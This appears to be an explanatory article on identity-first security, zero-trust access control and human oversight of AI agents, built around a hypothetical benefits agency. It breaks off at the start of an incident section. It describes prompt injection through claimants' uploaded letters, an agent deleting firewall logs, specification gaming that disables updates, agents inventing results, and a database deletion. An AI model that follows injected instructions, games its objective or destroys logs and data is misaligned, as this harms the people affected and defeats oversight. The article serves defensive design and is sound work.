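# Identity-first security and human oversight of automated decisions in government and business

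## What are identity-first security and human oversight meant to do?

Identity-first security is an approach to computer security in which an organisation grants or refuses each access request based on who or what is making it, rather than where on the network it comes from. Human oversight of automated decisions means having a person approve, watch or check what a machine decides or does. Companies and government bodies now apply both, often together, to systems built on artificial intelligence. Access control limits what a system can do, and the person is there to judge whether something the system is allowed to do is right in the case at hand.

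### Two kinds of system

An automated decision system scores people or cases, recommends how to handle them, or makes decisions about them. One example is a model that calculates a fraud score from the record of each benefit claim. A member of staff or another program usually then acts on the score.

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses nearly the same definition. The fullest official description is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It describes an agent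 as a model combined with tools, outside data sources, memory and a planning process. An operator can give the agent a loosely specified goal and let it work out the steps. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the task.

The safeguards work differently on these systems. A fraud model may need only read access to claims data, so tightening its access does little to reduce the main danger, which is someone acting on a wrong score. An agent does harm by sending, deleting or paying, and each of those actions goes through software that can block it.

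Suppose a government benefits agency runs an agent that reads case files, including documents that claimants have uploaded. The agent drafts decisions for caseworkers to sign, and it can also suspend a payment when a file suggests that the claimant no longer qualifies. It opens the file of a woman who hasn't answered two letters about her income, and the agency's rules now permit a suspension. She is in hospital, but the only record of this is a scanned letter that someone filed under the wrong heading.

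Real agencies are moving in this direction. According to FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, the US Social Security Administration recently asked industry for input on an AI strategy that includes agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Stopping someone's income is sensitive and not low-risk, so the invented agency has already gone beyond that advice.

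### From the network boundary to the single request

For a long time, organisations usually relied on firewalls at the boundary of their internal network to keep outsiders out. Anyone who had logged in to the network could reach many files and applications, so an attacker who got through the boundary could move around inside with little to stop them. This approach also no longer suited the way organisations worked once staff connected from home on their own devices and cloud providers held the data.

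In NIST's reference document *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) compare the older model, perimeter security, to an airport. Passengers go through one security checkpoint, and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. They propose shrinking the trusted area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each resource worth protecting.

Zero trust is the design rule that no request is trusted by default and each is checked. Designers who follow it assume that an attacker is already on the network. Every check must cover both authentication, which is proving that a person or program is who or what it claims to be, and authorization, which is deciding what that person or program may do. The benefits agent might authenticate successfully and still not be authorized to open the files of the agency's own employees.

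Rose and colleagues describe a design in which two components handle each request. When the agent tries to open a case file, an enforcement point in front of the file store intercepts the request and sends it to the policy decision point, the central service that allows or refuses each request under the organisation's rules. The decision point checks the agent's identity and the rules for that file, and may also check the time, the location or the condition of the machine. The enforcement point then opens the connection or blocks it. Access to one resource does not automatically give access to another.

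The NIST design grants access per session and does not always require a new check for each request. The requester may have been checked only "sometime recently". For agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a new check at every request, because an attacker who takes over an agent can exploit an old "allow" decision.

The rules should follow least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The benefits agent needs to read the open cases in its queue, but not the archive, and it has no reason to change a claimant's bank details. The agent carries an access token, a short digital credential that specifies what its holder may do and until when. The agent often works by delegation, in which a person or program gives it part of their authority to act on their behalf.

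Limiting an agent to part of a person's access matters. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agents and identity, describes people handing their own passwords to agents. The agent can then do whatever the person can, and the organisation loses track of which of them did what. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, objected to this kind of access in MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026): "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

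### Where the phrase comes from, and who sells it

The idea is older than the phrase. According to Rose and colleagues, an industry group named the Jericho Forum was publicising the limits of network boundaries in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. In Okta's *How Identity-First Security Reduces the Impact and Effectiveness of Attacks* (2022), the writer recalls a manager returning from a conference in 2012 and writing a related slogan, "Identity is the perimeter of security", on an office whiteboard.

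NIST's 2020 document sets out three ways to build a zero trust system. One of them, "enhanced identity governance", is very close to what is now called identity-first security and bases access rules mainly on the requester's identity. The other two work mainly by dividing up or reconfiguring the network. NIST treats the three as complementary and expects a full solution to include elements of each, so identity-first security is better understood as an emphasis within zero trust than as a rival to it. Even in the identity-led approach, the device and its condition can change the access decision.

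The phrase came to prominence in March 2021 through Gartner, a firm that sells technology research and advice. On 17 March, Gartner (2021) included "identity first security" in a closing list of trends from a conference for India. In a press release six days later, Gartner (2021) listed it second among the year's eight top trends. Gartner linked it to the older perimeter slogan and attributed its arrival to the pandemic, which had sent most office staff home, and to the SolarWinds attack. In that attack, intruders hid malicious code in updates to widely used network software, which Gartner said exposed how poorly organisations managed and monitored identities. Peter Firstbrook, a Gartner research vice president, said that organisations had spent heavily on login technology but very little on detecting attacks against it.

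Gartner's definition puts identity "at the center of security design", which gives an organisation no way to tell whether it has complied. The 2021 list also treated machine identities as a separate trend, in eighth place. In February 2026, Gartner (2026) made AI agents a separate trend too, saying that existing identity systems struggle to register them, issue their credentials and set rules for them.

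Companies that sell identity products quickly adopted the phrase. Eight months after Gartner's press release, *Identity-First Security is the New Perimeter* (Avner, 2021), written for the vendor Authomize, presented identity-first security as the successor to the network boundary and closed by urging organisations to adopt the right tools. Okta, another identity vendor, was promoting it in 2022, and the security company Entrust followed with *Why an Identity-First Security Strategy Is so Important* (Ramesh, 2024). The pitch now extends to AI agents in government. In *Agentic AI Raises the Stakes for Federal Identity Governance*, Apostolu, a product marketing manager at Okta, tells US agencies that agents make their identity problems more urgent.

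The commercial interest doesn't make the advice wrong, since the national security agencies behind the 2026 guidance recommend much the same controls and have no identity product to sell. The numbers call for more caution. Avner, for instance, repeats a finding that a second login step can help block 99% of attacks, which comes from Microsoft, a company that sells login products too.

### Before, during and after the action

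Human oversight can happen at three points, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend building in all of them.

In the strict sense, "human in the loop" means that a decision or action takes effect only after a person approves it. When the benefits agent prepares a suspension, a caseworker opens the file and confirms or refuses it, and the claimant keeps receiving money in the meantime. Each suspension takes up a caseworker's time, and a queue forms when there are many.

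In live monitoring, a supervisor watches the agent as it works and can stop it. At the event MeriTalk covered, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal said that employees responsible for an agent need "a kill switch". The switch only helps if somebody notices the trouble in time, and the agencies warn in their guidance that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A supervisor in the benefits agency might see that suspensions have jumped this morning, but she would probably not notice that one of them affects a woman in hospital.

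Review afterwards consists of audits, appeals and corrections. It costs less per action, and it can reveal patterns across hundreds of cases that no caseworker would see while approving one. Its value depends on how well the agency can undo what happened. If a claimant loses a flat because a suspended benefit made the rent payment bounce, the agency can restore the benefit but cannot easily get the flat back.

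Approval is the only one of these that puts a person between the decision and its effect, though people often call any of them "human in the loop". The agencies' guidance advises organisations to sort an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require prior approval for the high-impact ones. It also says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide where approval is necessary. Under this advice, the benefits agent can read files unattended but needs a person's approval to suspend a payment.

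A person in the process may still contribute nothing if their review is a rubber stamp, one that approves nearly everything without the scrutiny needed to find errors. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation over other evidence, or to stop looking for errors. Another is approval fatigue (NIST calls it consent fatigue), the decline in attention when people face many approval requests. Organisations sometimes track the override rate, the share of machine outputs that reviewers change or reject. A rate near zero is hard to interpret on its own, because it can result from either an excellent machine or an inattentive reviewer.

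### Why organisations use both

Access control can establish that the benefits agent is allowed to suspend payments. But the agent has the same permission whether the claimant has moved abroad or is in hospital, and checking its identity more carefully won't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to look at the file.

Security writers have begun to describe the same gap inside companies. Computer Weekly's *When your biggest security risk has never signed a contract* gives the example of an agent that reconciles accounts, with permission to read transaction ledgers and write to a table of discrepancies. When it meets an error it cannot resolve, it searches the profiles of wealthy customers for an explanation, and every step counts as authorised. The article calls this an architectural gap rather than a configuration failure, but that conclusion seems premature. With only those two permissions,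 the search should have failed, so someone must have given the agent more access than its task required, which least privilege would have prevented. The benefits agent is a harder case because it needs the power to suspend payments to do part of its job.

Someone may also trick the agent into misusing a power it properly holds. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a document uploaded to a benefits file.

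Human oversight also depends on access control, because nobody has to review actions the agent canntake. If it cannot change bank details, caseworkers can stop watching for that and focus on suspensions. Officials disagree about how far access limits can replace human review. At the event in Washington that MeriTalk reported, Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support, and preferred restricted privileges with continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, said that a human must always be in the loop.

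Some products combine the two safeguards. Okta's *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026) recommends that when an agent tries to delete a database or spend more than $1,000, the system should send a request about that specific action to a person's phone and wait for approval. The benefits agency could treat suspensions the same way, making the caseworker's approval another condition for access. According to Booth and colleagues, it is still an open question how to tie an agent's identity to that of the human who approves its actions. Solving this would let the agency prove which caseworker approved the suspension, but not whether she found the hospital letter before approving it.

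## How does identity-based access control limit an AI agent?

Before the benefits agent can open a case file, the agency's systems have to establish which agent is making the request, whose authority it is using and what that authority covers. Most of the technology for this is older than AI agents. Engineers built it to let programs call one another safely and to let people give one application access to their account in another. When the agent opens the file of the woman in hospital, its request depends on a registration, a proof of identity, a delegated token and a policy check. The systems then log the request, and the token expires.

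### Registration

The agency first enters the agent in a register. The entry lists a unique name (say, case-review-07), the person responsible for the agent, its purpose, the actions it may take and a date by which someone must renew or retire it. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) has a similar list and adds that temporary agents should expire automatically.

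In their May 2026 guidance, often called the Five Eyes guidance after the five countries' intelligence alliance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell operators to compare the register regularly with the agents that are running. Systems should also refuse any agent or cryptographic key that is missing from the register. The register then limits access as well as listing agents, so a developer's new agent can't open any case files until somebody registers it.

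Booth and colleagues leave open what the entry should contain, and whether an agent should keep one identity or receive a new one for each task. A lasting identity makes it easier to follow an agent's behaviour over months, while a new one for each task limits how long a stolen credential is useful. They also list the SCIM standard, which lets an organisation create, update and revoke identities across many systems at once, so staff don't have to remember every database that listed the agent when the agency retires it.

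### Proof of identity

Anyone can type the name case-review-07, so the agent needs a way to prove the name is its own. The quickest method is an API key, a fixed string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST warns that anyone who gets hold of the key can use it, that it usually gives access to all of a service's functions, and that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a contractor copied the agent's key from a log, the file store could not distinguish the contractor's requests from the agent's.

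Public-key cryptography avoids this. The agent signs its messages with a private key, which it never sends to anyone. The file store checks the signature with the matching public key. A certificate signed by the agency links that public key to the name case-review-07.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) defines how to issue such identities to running programs, and SPIRE is software that implements it. When the agent's program starts, it requests an identity from a SPIRE component on the same machine. SPIRE checks facts about the machine and the program, such as which server the program is running on and which software package it came from, against what the administrators registered. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate and renews it automatically. Nobody has to paste a password into the agent's settings, so there is no long-lived secret for the contractor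 to find.

The agent then connects to the file store through mutual TLS, a form of the encryption websites use, in which both the agent and the file store present certificates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend mutual TLS for every call between agents and services. They also want a fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call, and evidence that the agent is running the expected, unmodified code.

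That last check covers less for an AI agent than for ordinary software, because much of what the agent does depends on text it has just read. An agent with a genuine certificate and unmodified code can still follow a prompt injection in an uploaded letter. One response is to focus more on the environment in which the agent runs than on its reasoning. The identity vendor SpruceID (2026) proposes attaching the agent's identity and permissions to that environment, so that the same limits apply whatever the model produces.

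### The delegated token

Caseworker-218 logs in and asks the agent to prepare the cases in her queue. The agent now needs part of her authority but should not have her password. OAuth 2.0, the most widely used standard for delegating access, exists for this purpose. The agent sends evidence of her login and proof of its own identity to the agency's authorization server, which issues access tokens. If the agency's rules let her delegate this work to this agent, the server returns a new token that identifies both of them. This step, called token exchange, is an extension of OAuth.

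In simplified form, the token looks like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | caseworker-218 | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| Actor | case-review-07 | The agent making the request |
| Scope | Read open cases, draft suspensions | The kinds of action the token covers |
| Audience | Case-file store | The only system that should accept the token |
| Expiry | 10:15 | The time at which the token stops working |

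The server signs the token, so the agent can't add a permission without making the signature invalid. At 10:02 the agent sends the token to the file store with a request to read case 4471, the file of the woman in hospital. The signature is valid, the token is meant for this store, it has not expired and its scope covers reading. If the policy check also passes, the store opens the file.

At 10:04 the agent tries to change the bank account on case 4471. The store rejects the request because the token's scope does not cover it, although caseworker-218 could make the same change herself. The store would reject the request whatever the cause, such as a misread task or a hidden instruction in a document.

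The actor field matters most when someone investigates that attempt. Without it, the log would show caseworker-218 trying to redirect a claimant's money. Saxe, Lombardo and colleagues (2025) argue for explicit "on-behalf-of" arrangements of this kind, in which the agent proves what authority it has been given but remains identifiable as a separate party.

Delegation must not give the caseworker new powers either. If she handles only northern cases and the agent can read every case in the country, she could use it to get a file she isn't allowed to open. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) describes guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of the cloud provider AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They say that if a person can't retrieve a record through the normal application, an agent acting for that person shouldn't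 be able to either. They want the system to filter records before they reach the model, because a user can get a model to ignore an instruction to withhold them. In effect, the agent can use only the permissions it shares with the caseworker.

Some requests don't come from a caseworker. AWS notes in its guidance that a schedule, an alarm or another agent can also start an agent. If the benefits agent processes the queue at 3 a.m., the token's subject is the agent itself, and the only person connected to the request is the owner listed in the register. There are no caseworker permissions to overlap with the agent's, so the agency has to narrow the agent's own permissions to get the same protection.

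### The policy check

The token authorizes kinds of action, and the policy decision point decides whether to allow each request. It receives the names of the caseworker and the agent, the case number, the action and the time. A rule might allow the agent to read a case only if the case is open, it is in this caseworker's queue and the agent's registration is active. Case 4471 meets these conditions. The policy decision point would refuse a request to read a case in a colleague's queue, even though the token's scope covers reading open cases.

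Rittenhouse and Johnson call default-deny the most critical design pattern for securing agents. Under default-deny, the system refuses every tool call that no rule permits. They suggest using Cedar or Open Policy Agent to write the rules and apply them to requests. The rules run outside the model, so an attacker cannot change which calls are permitted by manipulating the model.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise checking every request, and illustrate this with a hypothetical customer-support agent. An organisation adds a scheduling component from another company and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on old authorization decisions and can still call sensitive account functions. The organisation has also separated its agents poorly, so the attacker moves on to the ones that handle billing and refunds.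 A check at each call could have stopped the account functions from running, but only if the rules took account of something that had changed since start-up, because the original rules would have allowed the calls every time.

Enforcement points and decision points often come from different suppliers. AuthZEN, a specification from the standards body OpenID Foundation, gives them a common format for access requests and decisions. Writing the access rules is harder. Booth and colleagues ask, for example, how an organisation should handle data that becomes more sensitive when an agent combines it. Separate rules might permit the agent to read an address, a hospital letter and a payment history, while no rule covers the summary it makes from all three.

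### The log entry and the end of access

The file store and the decision point each record the time, the caseworker, the agent, the case, the action and the result. The refusal at 10:04 is probably the more useful entry, because an agent whose job is to read cases has no obvious reason to access a bank account.

An agent should not be able to edit log entries. In a scenario invented by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an insider asks an agent that installs security updates to "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them because its permissions allow it. The agencies therefore advise keeping agents in environments without write access to logs. Booth and colleagues also want a tamper-proof record of what an agent intended, but list this as an unsolved problem. A signature can protect the agent's stated reason from later editing, but it can't show that this reason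 caused the action.

The token expires at 10:15, and the agent has to request another. Cancelling the token earlier is harder because the file store can verify a signed token without contacting the authorization server. This is fast, but if the agency withdraws the token at 10:05, the store receives no notice and would keep accepting it for ten minutes. An agent that sends one request a second could make 600 requests in that time. If the decision point looks up the agent's registration at each request, staff can mark the registration inactive and the next request fails.

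Short credential lifetimes are still a useful backup when a system skips the lookup. The agencies advise replacing static secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends, and removing any extra rights as soon as the sub-task that needed them is finished. For an incident, Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend revoking credentials, suspending sessions and blocking outgoing traffic together. These steps stop further actions, but if the agent has already suspended a payment, somebody still has to reverse the suspension.

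### Stolen tokens, coarse permissions and chains of agents

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. If the agent's token for reading cases leaks at 10:03 and expires at 10:15, a thief has twelve minutes to use it. An OAuth extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) ties the token to a private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key in the token. With each request, the agent also signs a short statement containing the address it is calling, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The file store checks that the key used to sign the statement matches the fingerprint. A thief who has the token but not the private key can't produce a valid statement, and copying an old one doesn't help much because it is valid only briefly and for the same address.

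NIST credits DPoP with stopping "many" kinds of token theft, but an attacker who controls the agent's machine may be able to use the key there to produce genuine signatures. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft by Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), covers how to keep attackers from obtaining tokens. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

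A genuine token held by the right agent may still be too broad. If the agency adds "suspend payments" to the token's scope, the agent can suspend any payment in the system until the token expires. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR), another OAuth extension, replaces that short label with a structured description. The agent could ask for permission to suspend one payment, on case 4471, from 1 December, for no longer than a month. If it then tried to suspend the payment on case 4472, the payment system would compare the request with the description and refuse.

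RAR supplies the format for these descriptions, but the agency must still decide which details define a suspension. The payment system must also check each detail, because including the case number in the token has no effect if the system ignores it.

Access is harder to limit when agents call other agents. The benefits agent might pass an uploaded letter to a document-reading agent, which sends it to a translation service. If each passes on the original token, the translation service can read every open case in the queue. If each uses its own account instead, the translation service has no record of which caseworker the work is for, and its account probably has broad permissions because it serves everybody. Token exchange can list the earlier agents in a chain, but under that standard only the current actor counts in the access decision.

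Transaction Tokens are a proposed way to limit an agent's authority. The system creates a short-lived token for one piece of work, recording the caseworker, the purpose and the relevant details, and each party passes this context to the next. According to NIST, the aim is to help ensure that authority shrinks with each delegation. The translation service would receive authority only to handle one letter from case 4471.

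The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents change their own privileges. They would let an agent delegate without prior approval only if the delegation has an expiry time and the chain of grants is recorded. They also recommend separate roles for coordinating, reading and acting. At the benefits agency, the agent that reads claimants' uploads could not then suspend anything, because a separate agent that never opens uploads would carry out suspensions. To cause a suspension, an instruction hidden in a letter would have to pass through the handover between the two agents, which the agency can restrict to a few fixed fields.

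### Connecting to tools through the Model Context Protocol

Agents increasingly reach files and services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common method for AI systems to discover and use outside tools. The agency might put its case-file store behind an MCP server with tools such as "search cases" and "read document". Booth and colleagues note that MCP authorizes agents mainly through OAuth and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth 2.0.

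In OAuth's terms, the agent's software is the client and the MCP server is the protected resource. When the agent connects without a token, the server rejects the request and directs the agent to an authorization server. The caseworker signs in there, sees which permissions the agent is requesting and approves them. The agent receives a token issued for that MCP server and attaches it to each later request. The MCP server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not forward the agent's token to the systems behind it. Without those rules, a carelessly built MCP server could collect tokens that work on other services.

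This gives the agency a standard connection, but whoever sets up the server still decides how fine-grained the permissions are. If "read document" and "delete document" share one scope, the caseworker can't approve one without the other. SpruceID also complains of the "per-interaction friction" of traditional OAuth delegation, which assumes someone is at a browser to approve connections. If an agent finds a new tool at midnight, it has to wait for that person unless the agency has approved the tool in advance.

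MCP also lets a server request more information from the user during a task, a feature called elicitation. For example, a server could ask caseworker-218 which of two addresses is current. NIST warns that the same feature could be used to request her password, after which the agent could impersonate her and bypass the delegated arrangement. The MCP specification warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but a badly built or malicious server could still do so.

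### Tying an approval to one exact action

A caseworker's general "yes" isn't enough to authorize a suspension, because the agent could obtain approval for one case and use it on another. Existing standards provide most of what a stricter arrangement needs.

The agent prepares a structured request to suspend the payment on case 4471 from 1 December. The authorization server sends the request to the caseworker through a channel the agent doesn't control, such as an application on her phone. She confirms it by signing the case number and date with a key stored on the phone. The server then issues a token that is valid only for that suspension, can be used once, and expires after two minutes. If the agent changes the case number or date, the payment system detects the mismatch and refuses the request. The log records her signature alongside the agent's.

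Booth and colleagues nevertheless treat as open questions how to link an agent to its approver and how to trace the agent's actions back to a human authorization so that neither can later be denied. An agency that builds its own software for one known action can already do this. Varied actions, and the need for several organisations' systems to interpret the same approval, are bigger obstacles than the cryptography.

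Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions the organisation cannot fully predict when deploying it. The same uncertainty affects approvals. The caseworker could approve whole plans, which NIST calls "flight plans", but the agent may need to depart from one when a document turns out to be missing. Asking her again at every departure brings back the approval fatigue that NIST warns about.

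Another question is whether the caseworker really gave the approval. NIST describes people who run agents on their own computers under their own accounts. An agent with that access might be able to press the approval button itself, and the record would show the caseworker's name. A separate phone or security key helps prevent this. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless login, is working on agent credentials bound to a user's identity, though NIST describes the work as at an early stage.

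The person's understanding of the request must also match what the machine will do. A caseworker doesn't read database fields, so software has to translate them into a sentence, which is what she approves. If the agent writes that sentence, the agent can leave things out. In a later post, SpruceID recommends that requests for extra permissions make sense without the conversation that led to them. Project Navi's proposal to NIST for software-development agents would place a broker between the untrusted agent and the program that carries out privileged actions, and include an informed-consent step for the human. Both are design proposals, and neither is evidence that people understand what they approve.

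### NIST's project

NIST published its concept paper in February 2026 and took comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project rather than guidance for organisations. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence would build working examples from commercial products, and NIST asked what those examples should cover. The candidates are agents for office work, security and software development. NIST has left out agents from untrusted outside sources for now, but a benefits agency will also have to deal with them once claimants start using their own agents to file claims.

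More than 600 responses arrived, according to the listing for Galluzzo's talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). On 27 October, NIST then published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. The principles also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, which is why the policy check is put outside the model. They cover consumer as well as business uses, a wider scope than NIST had in February.

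NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet meet all ten. The listing for Galluzzo's talk on 10 November still described the demonstration project as "planned". NIST intends to finish the project with a practice guide containing example designs and build details from its laboratory.

NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". Biometric Update attributes the change to a September 2026 executive order on the terms federal agencies use. The project and the agents it covers have not changed. NIST has released a summary of the comments through a new online resource hub and now takes feedback continuously instead of setting a deadline.

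NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran a separate request for information on agent security in early 2026. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds support in the filings for unique agent credentials, limited authorization and revocation at machine speed. It also reports a consensus that NIST's existing Digital Identity Guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta and Cloudflare, two of the companies it lists, sell products that provide such controls, so their support for the controls is unsurprising and slightly less informative than their agreement that the guidelines are incomplete.

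### Which parts are ready, and who uses them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, finished the central ones for identity-based access control years ago. The newer ones mostly cover work that involves several agents or organisations.

| Piece | Purpose | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OAuth 2.0 | Limited access without sharing a password | IETF standard, 2012 |
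| Token exchange | One token for both person and agent | IETF standard, 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Permission for a precisely described action | IETF standard, 2023 |
| DPoP | Protection against stolen tokens | IETF standard, 2023 |
| SPIFFE | Cryptographic identity for running programs | Published specification with working software |
| MCP | Connection between agents and tools | Published; its authorization follows draft OAuth 2.1 |
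| OAuth 2.1 | Revision of OAuth 2.0 | Draft |
| Transaction Tokens | Shrinking authority along a chain | In development |

Other drafts try to combine these pieces for agents. NHI Management Group, which writes about software identities, says one of them, AIMS, requires the identity system to keep track of who authorised a delegation, what it covers and when it should end. The group says this is much harder than managing credentials, because the limits may change with the task or with what the user wants.

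The agency could therefore build nearly all of the single-agent arrangement from finished standards. There is much less evidence that organisations do this for their agents. Ordinary software has long used OAuth and SPIFFE, and NIST reports that many vendors are building agent registries, credentials and delegation tools. But a product that supports these controls may still run with them switched off, and NIST calls password sharing with agents a common pattern. In its response to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) writes that the identity infrastructure agents depend on is "still maturing in its use and deployment".

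The available figures come from vendors. *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, a blog post by Zuplo, cites a 2026 survey analysis by another vendor, Kiteworks. It found that 63% of organisations could not enforce limits on the purposes for which their agents act, 60% could not quickly terminate a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. These figures are self-reported, and both companies benefit if readers find them alarming. They are consistent with NIST's observation that many organisations, even with zero trust in place, have not made short-term, task-by-task access routine for the people and programs they already had.

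## Which failures do identity controls not prevent?

An organisation that lets an AI agent use a shared password can replace it with a better method from the finished standards. But an agent with a genuine credential and a narrowly scoped token can pass every check and still cause harm. An agency needs to know which failure occurred, because tightening logins after a wrong but permitted decision probably won't prevent the same decision from being made again.

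### Failures of poor practice

Most of the practices NIST criticises in early agent projects predate agents, including shared passwords, long-lived keys and checking permissions only once, at start-up. Lost and misused tokens have caused serious security incidents for years, and agents now give people a reason to create more of them.

Granting broad access is probably the hardest of these habits to break, because it saves everyone time until something goes wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners cite a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. NIST expects such access to be more dangerous with agents than it was with people. An agent with a vague instruction may quickly try many routes to its goal, using tools or data nobody expected it to touch.

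The agencies' guidance combines several of these habits in a hypothetical procurement scenario. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to the finance system, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without triggering an alert. The attack takes longer to discover because the log shows a trusted agent doing its usual work.

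Better identity management would interrupt this attack at several points. The organisation could give the tool its own identity with no authority over payments and check every request against current rules. But the agent must keep its power to approve payments because that is part of its job, so an attacker who can influence the requests it receives might still get a payment approved.

### A trusted agent misused by someone with less authority

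Security engineers call it a confused deputy problem when a person without the authority to do something gets a more privileged program to do it for them. The program is the deputy, and it is called confused because it carries out the wrong person's wishes.

In the agencies' other hypothetical, an update agent deletes firewall logs at an insider's request. The insider is not in the privileged IT group and presumably couldn't delete the logs himself, but the agent can write to the whole file system.

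Identity controls can handle this version. If the agent may use only the permissions it shares with the person asking, the deletion fails.

The shared-permissions rule does not prevent prompt injection, because it depends on knowing whose request the agent is carrying out. Suppose a claimant uploads a letter to the benefits agency containing a hidden instruction to recommend that his payments continue. Caseworker-218 asks the agent to review his case, and the agent reads the letter and follows the instruction. The token correctly names the caseworker and the agent. The case is open and in her queue, and drafting a recommendation is within the token's scope, so the policy decision point allows it, even though the recommendation came from the claimant, who has no authority over his own case.

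Authentication establishes which program is calling and for whom, but not who wrote each sentence the model read before the call. The caseworker's task and the claimant's letter both reach the model as text, and the model may treat part of the letter as a task. The agencies also mention text from phishing emails that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware, web pages that an agent finds by searching, and tools that return instructions along with their results.

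They recommend filters that look for injected instructions, and a clear order of priority among the sources of text. They claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, which is probably right. The benefits agency could avoid the problem entirely by not letting the agent read claimants' uploads, but reading them is a large part of the agent's job.

### A permitted action that is wrong

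The agent can do harm even when nobody tricks it, because a policy decision point can apply only the rules people have written, using the facts they have recorded. For example, the agency could add a rule that blocks suspensions during a hospital stay. This would help claimants whose letters staff had filed correctly, but it would not help the woman in hospital. Her letter is under the wrong heading, so the hospital field in her record is empty and the rule would not block her suspension.

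The agent may also pursue its goal in a way its owner never wanted. The agencies imagine an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they cause restarts. They call this specification gaming, in which an agent meets its stated objective but defeats the purpose behind it. The agencies recommend explicit "do-not-do" rules, but an agent forbidden to turn off updates might postpone them every night instead, unless the rules forbid that too.

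Factual errors have the same effect. Language models sometimes make up plausible information when they don't know something, and the agencies warn that agents often don't indicate when they are relying on the model's memory rather than on a document. If the benefits agent misreads a monthly income as a weekly one, its request to suspend the payment looks the same as a correct request.

### Harmless permissions that combine into a harmful one

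The benefits agency might let its agent read open cases and send letters to claimants, as staff do every day. With both permissions, the agent could put one claimant's medical details in a letter to another. A policy check that considers each request separately would allow both requests.

A rule can connect the two by allowing an agent that has opened case 4471 to write only to that claimant until it starts a new session. This works, but somebody has to notice the dangerous pair first. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs of tools and 6,840 sequences of three different tools. Nearly all are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones hard to find. A stricter design would treat everything the agent produces as if it were as sensitive as the most sensitive item the agent has read. That would catch combinations nobody foresaw, but it would also stop a lot of ordinary letters.

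This gets worse when several agents work together. In another hypothetical scenario from the agencies, a small coordination flaw leads agents for planning, searching and acting to keep handing one another unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some start inventing results, which the others accept as true. One then selects a harmful tool, which spreads instructions to the rest. No single permission explains the outcome, the logs are fragmented, and investigators may struggle to work out which agent or design choice caused the damage.

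### Five incidents

The real incidents are more mixed than the hypothetical ones, and in several of them an ordinary access control was missing.

| Incident | What access did the agent or token have? | Which control was missing? | Would better identity control have stopped it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Tokens for customers' Salesforce records and other services | Protection against stolen tokens, and faster revocation | Probably most of it |
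| Replit, July 2025 | Power to delete a live database | Separation of development from live data | Yes |
| AWS, December 2025 | A wrongly configured role, according to Amazon | A correct role, and review by a second engineer | Probably |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | No account on the portal | Secure portal software, and live monitoring at OpenAI | Not at the portal |
| Gym bookings, reported August 2026 | Not public | Probably a check on whose booking the agent was changing | Partly |

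#### The stolen Drift tokens

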